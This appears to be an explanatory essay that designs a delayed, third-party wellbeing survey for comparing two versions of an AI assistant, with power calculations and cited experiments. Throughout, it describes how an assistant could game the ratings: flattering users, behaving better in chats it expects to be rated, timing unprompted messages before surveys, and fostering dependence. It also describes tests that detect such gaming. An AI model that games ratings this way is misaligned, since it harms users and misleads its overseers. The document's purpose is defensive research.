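Suppose a company has an assistant with 8 million users and wants to know whether a newly trained version, variant B, leaves people better off than the current one, variant A. With enough volunteers, the company can detect a difference in wellbeing ratings of about 0.02 standard deviations by combining a hidden draw, a random delay and an outside survey firm. It would use the ratings mainly to choose between finished variants, and only later, if at all, to fit a reward model.

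### A precedent at Meta

The closest precedent is *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025), in which Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid people to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 US election, while a control group stayed off for only one. Meta sent the invitations and deactivated the accounts, and NORC, a survey organisation, asked the questions. The researchers linked the answers to Meta's records and weighted them to represent regular users. The outside academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block the results. The five extra weeks away improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users.

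Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, but only about 6% of them clicked, and 19,857 ended up in the main sample. Answering an occasional text message takes much less commitment than six weeks off Facebook, so a larger share of people should agree to it, but the 20% assumed below is a guess.

### The scheme step by step

1. Ask for consent. Every user sees a page outside the chat that explains the study and asks for a yes or no. If 20% agree, the company has 1.6 million volunteers. Each gives the survey firm a phone number and rates their life from 0 to 10 as a baseline.
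2. Assign the variants. A random number gives each volunteer A or B, with 800,000 people on each, and they keep that variant for twelve weeks. Both groups see the same notice about an update, so neither has a reason to feel singled out. Allcott and colleagues gave their control group a week off partly for this reason.
3. Let the effects build up. Nobody receives a request in the first four weeks, because some changes, such as a desire for AI companionship, take many chats to develop.
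4. Draw users after their chats. A university acts as the key holder. On each of the next 56 nights, it gives every volunteer a 1-in-80 chance of selection, regardless of earlier draws. This selects about half of them at least once, or 400,000 per variant. The rating goes with the person's latest closed conversation. People who have stopped using the assistant stay in the draw.
5. Wait, then ask. The university picks a random daytime moment one to five days later. The survey firm then sends a text message asking how satisfied the person is with their life and how they feel right now. If the assistant can read the user's messages, software outside the model hides this one.
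6. Link the answers. The university matches each answer to its variant, conversation and hours since the last chat, and shows the company only averages.
7. Weight and compare. The university estimates each person's response probability separately for each variant, using the baseline rating and records from before the assignment. The main comparison uses only the first request to each person.
8. Repeat the study for the next version. Anderson and colleagues ask providers to rerun the same wellbeing evaluations after every major update.

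### What 40,000 answers can detect

If 10% of people answer, each variant gets 40,000 ratings. The smallest difference that the scheme has an 80% chance of detecting is

2.80 × √(2 ÷ 40,000) = 0.020 standard deviations,

or 0.04 points on a 0-to-10 scale with a standard deviation of 2. That is a third of the effect of five extra weeks off Facebook.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise. Suppose half the people answer 15% of the time and the other half 5%. The weighted average then depends heavily on the few answers from the second half, and 40,000 weighted ratings give an estimate only as precise as 30,000 unweighted ones would.

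The baseline rating more than makes up for this. *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (2026) sets out the usual method, called CUPED, which replaces each rating with

rating − θ × (baseline rating − average baseline rating),

where θ is the covariance of the two ratings divided by the variance of the baseline. If the ratings correlate at r, this multiplies the variance by 1 − r². The table assumes that r is 0.7.

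| Stage | Equivalent ratings per variant | Smallest detectable difference (standard deviations) | In points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 40,000 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Weighted | 30,000 | 0.023 | 0.046 |
| Weighted, with baseline | 59,000 | 0.016 | 0.033 |

The baseline also corrects for chance differences between the groups. In the Facebook experiment, the people who stayed off for six weeks happened to start in a worse emotional state than the control group. Without a baseline, that difference would have hidden some of the benefit.

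These figures depend on recruitment. If only 5% of users volunteered, the unadjusted figure would double to 0.04 standard deviations. Asking the same people more often would hardly help, because three ratings from one person, correlated at 0.7, carry as much information as 1.25 ratings from different people.

### Which options add protection

| Option | Gaming it removes | Gaming it leaves | Effect on response | Effect on attribution |
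|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay of one to five days | A cheerful ending that lifts the rating | Mood boosts from later chats, dependence | Probably lower, especially inside an app | Weaker, because other events intervene |
| Random moment | Extra charm before an expected request | Constant flattery, frequent short visits | Slightly lower | Little change |
| Hidden draw after the chat | Good behaviour only in rated chats | Flattery in every chat, targeting of susceptible users | None | None |
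| Separate channel | Blocking, timing or answering the request | Anything that changes the user's mood or standards | Lower if the sender is unfamiliar | Requires a code to link answers |
| Third party that draws and links | Leaks through the developer's systems | The same as for a separate channel | Uncertain | Slower, with less detail for the developer |
| Weighting for non-response | Some of the gain from changing who answers | Silence that the records cannot predict | None | Noisier comparisons |
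| Paid panel with a high response rate | Most of the gain from changing who answers | Lasting influence | Much higher | Too few ratings to trace individual chats |

A delay and a separate channel each add protection. Ratings requested by an immediate text message would still reflect the mood left by the chat, and a delayed form inside the app would let the assistant influence who sees it. A large sample and a panel also complement each other.

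Random timing adds little protection against gaming beyond what the hidden draw provides. If the assistant can't tell who will get a request, it can't prepare for one, even if every request arrives exactly three days after the draw. The random delay is still useful because it varies the time since the last chat, which helps measure the last-contact effect. Once the channel is separate, a third party also adds little protection against gaming by the assistant. It mainly protects users' privacy and prevents the company from influencing the results.

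No combination removes lasting influence, such as dependence that raises ratings for months.

### Three tests on the ratings

Six tests can help show whether the assistant is gaming the scheme. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and they are independent, there is a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring p < 0.008 for each test reduces this to about 5%. Such corrections can matter a lot. Allcott and colleagues' Instagram result had a p-value of 0.016 alone and 0.14 after they adjusted for all 61 outcomes in the wider study. The detectable effects below use the 5% threshold and would be about a quarter larger with the stricter one.

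**Does the gap between in-conversation and delayed ratings widen?** If training teaches the assistant to please people on the spot, in-conversation ratings will rise faster than delayed ones. To check this, the company can ask the same questions at the end of some randomly chosen chats and keep those chats out of training. With 10,000 such answers per variant, it could detect the gap widening by about 0.09 points from one round of training to the next.

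In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, immediate ratings tracked true utility for the adviser trained on hindsight ratings (p = 0.0005) but not for the one trained on immediate ratings (p = 0.47). The company should therefore ask some people for both immediate and hindsight ratings and check that the two still correlate.

The gap could also widen because people start discussing different things. Kirk and colleagues found that people who had emotional conversations at first liked the chatbot more than those who discussed politics, by 3.9 points out of 100, but after a month their emotional health was slightly worse, by 0.06 standard deviations. The company should next compare chats in which the user opened with the same topic. If the gap is still widening among these chats, it should stop training and go back to an earlier version.

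The company should also compare the reward model's predictions with real outcomes. At Meta, Nie and colleagues found that their reward model scored the twelfth version's replies higher in 70.7% of comparisons, even though real engagement had fallen. They now recommend keeping that figure below 65%.

If ratings fall more steeply for B than for A as the hours since last contact increase, that would suggest B owes more of its score to mood left over from the chat. If a quarter of the answers arrive within 12 hours of a chat, the scheme can detect a difference as small as about 0.09 points between the two variants' falls.

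Such a fall may not be a sign of gaming, because real comfort also fades. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that talking to a chatbot improved momentary wellbeing more than journaling did, particularly when people discussed negative topics. People also choose when to chat, so the next step is to pay a random group of volunteers to avoid all chatbots for three days before they answer. If B's lead disappears in that group, it probably came from recent contact.

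**Do response rates differ between variants?** *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) recommends checking the balance between groups at each stage of an experiment, which here means assignment, selection, delivery and answering. Without gaming, the rates should match. They roughly did in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, where dropout did not differ significantly between conditions (p = 0.36). In Allcott and colleagues' experiments, however, people who stayed off for longer were about two percentage points more likely to complete the final survey.

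With 400,000 requests per variant, the scheme can detect a difference of 0.19 percentage points in response rate. Even a gap that small matters because it can shift the average rating. Suppose 800 of B's 40,000 respondents stop responding, which lowers the response rate by 0.2 percentage points, and they would have given a 4 when the average is 7. B's average rises by 0.06 points, which is more than the difference in ratings the scheme is meant to detect.

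The cause may be mechanical, such as a phone network that blocks some messages. In *Good Question!* (2026), an experiment on giving positive feedback to people who post questions online, the control group lost 32.8% of its sample and one treated group lost 28.5%. Unanswered questions were more likely to disappear from the site, and the control group had more of them.

The company should first find the stage where the gap appears. If it appears at the answering stage, the company should then compare response rates among people with similar baseline ratings. The results of *Good Question!* held up under Lee bounds, but those bounds would be too wide here. Discarding the highest or lowest 2% of ratings shifts an average by about 0.1 points, more than twice the difference the scheme is meant to detect.

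### Three tests on the assistant

**Does behaviour change when the model is told a chat will or will not be rated?** The company can take 2,000 stored conversations and add a line to the assistant's instructions saying that the user will, or will not, rate the chat. The assistant then writes the next reply under each version, and judges who can't see the added line score the replies for flattery. None of these replies should enter training. More flattery in the "rated" version would suggest that the assistant has learned to respond to cues about scoring.

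An innocent explanation is that the line tells the assistant what its operator cares about. The company can test this with a third version that says the user's wellbeing matters but doesn't mention a rating. If only the mention of a rating changes the replies, the next step is to look for similar cues in real chats. Passing this test proves little, because an assistant that flatters everyone will also pass.

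**Do unprompted messages cluster before survey dates?** Some assistants can message users without being asked. If the draw is hidden from them, they should send no more messages on the day before a request than on other days. At two messages per user per week, about 230,000 would fall in the 24 hours before the scheme's 800,000 first requests, so a 1% increase would be detectable.

Weekly routines could cause a false alarm, for example if both surveys and reminders go out mainly on weekdays. The university can rule this out by drawing dummy survey dates in the same way and sending nothing on them. If messages cluster more before the real dates than before the dummy ones, information is leaking. The company should then search everything the assistant can read for traces of the survey and discard the affected ratings.

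**Does pausing unprompted messages change the ratings?** The company can turn them off for a random 10% of each variant's users, starting when the requests begin. By pooling both variants, it could detect a change of about 0.07 points. If the messages only lift mood briefly, pausing them should lower momentary mood but barely change life evaluation.

Ratings may also fall because the messages were useful, for example as reminders to take medicine. The next step is to pause reminders and friendly check-ins separately, and for longer. If ratings dip for a few weeks and then recover, users had probably come to depend on the messages. If ratings stay low, that suggests the messages had a real benefit.

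The result also depends on what people do instead. In Allcott and colleagues' study, people who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent about three quarters of it on other apps. Users who stop getting messages from one assistant may also turn to another.

### A rehearsal with simulated users

Before recruiting anyone, the company can train a small model against a simulated version of the scheme. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training on simulated feedback, so this test can expose some problems quickly.

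A language model plays the users, while an ordinary program keeps track of each user's leftover mood, lasting benefit and dependence. A second language model scores each reply for flattery, useful help and encouragement to rely on the assistant. The program uses these scores to update the three quantities, lets each fade at its own rate, and adds them up with some noise to produce a rating. The company knows how much each simulated user has really benefited, which it can't know for real people.

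It then trains five copies of the model, each with a different reward:

- ratings at the end of each chat
- ratings on a fixed date that the model knows
- ratings from the full scheme
- the true benefit
- random numbers

The copy trained on the full scheme should flatter less than the one trained on end-of-chat ratings, because the delay removes much of the leftover mood. It may still encourage dependence, which the delay does little to remove. If it flatters just as much as the other copy, the scheme probably has a flaw.

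The copy trained on random numbers shows which habits appear regardless of the reward. Nie and colleagues removed emojis from the text their reward model scored, but the average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages.

The rehearsal can also show whether the six tests work. For example, the company could plant a note about an upcoming survey in the assistant's memory and see whether the test for clustered messages detects it. The company should run the training both with and without realistic noise. With the noise, a small model may learn nothing from the ratings, and good behaviour would then show only that the signal was too weak to exploit.

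A rehearsal can't show how quickly people's moods fade, who becomes dependent or which unhappy users stop answering, because the company has to choose these inputs itself. Simulated users also behave differently from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators and found that the simulators gave uniformly positive feedback, while the people expressed dissatisfaction when they had reason to. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary chat models make poor simulated users because their messages are too predictable and cooperative. Using several different simulators helps a little. Any loophole found in the rehearsal is worth fixing, but finding none is only weak evidence that the scheme will be safe with people.

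### A version for 2,000 ratings

A small developer who can afford only 2,000 ratings should spend them on a paid panel, with 1,000 for each variant. The panel could reliably detect a difference as small as 2.80 × √(2 ÷ 1,000) = 0.125 standard deviations, or 0.25 points. If volunteers also give a baseline rating at no extra cost, this falls to 0.09 standard deviations, or 0.18 points. But if the baseline ratings count toward the 2,000, the panel shrinks to 500 people per variant and the precision is no better than without them.

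This is a respectable trial by current standards. *Tailored to you* reports a five-day Google DeepMind study designed to recruit 380 people per group and detect effects of 0.30 standard deviations. But 2,000 ratings would be too few to detect an effect as small as that of leaving Facebook. The developer should use them only to test large changes, such as a much warmer personality or a new memory feature.

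Each person could instead use each variant for a month, in random order, and rate their life after each month. With 1,000 people, this design could detect a difference of about 0.07 standard deviations, or 0.14 points. It works only if the first variant's effects don't carry over into the second month, so it is a poor way to study dependence.

The developer also has to keep people in the panel. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and only 37% answered again about a year later. The researchers used a Heckman correction, which models who returns alongside the outcome. At a 37% return rate, the developer would need about 5,400 recruits to get 2,000 late ratings. Allcott and colleagues kept 90% of their Facebook participants for about two months, a rate that would reduce the number to about 2,200. Asking after a month is therefore more practical than asking after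 a year.

A hidden draw, a random delay and a text message from an outside survey service cost little at this scale. The developer can also run the rehearsal, the test with added instructions and the search for clustered messages, since none of them uses up ratings. The response-rate test is much weaker, because with 1,100 people per variant it would detect only gaps of about 3.6 percentage points or more.

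Even without a significant result, the developer can choose the variant with the higher average rating. If the true difference is 0.05 standard deviations, this choice will be correct 87% of the time. The developer should not fit a reward model to so few ratings.
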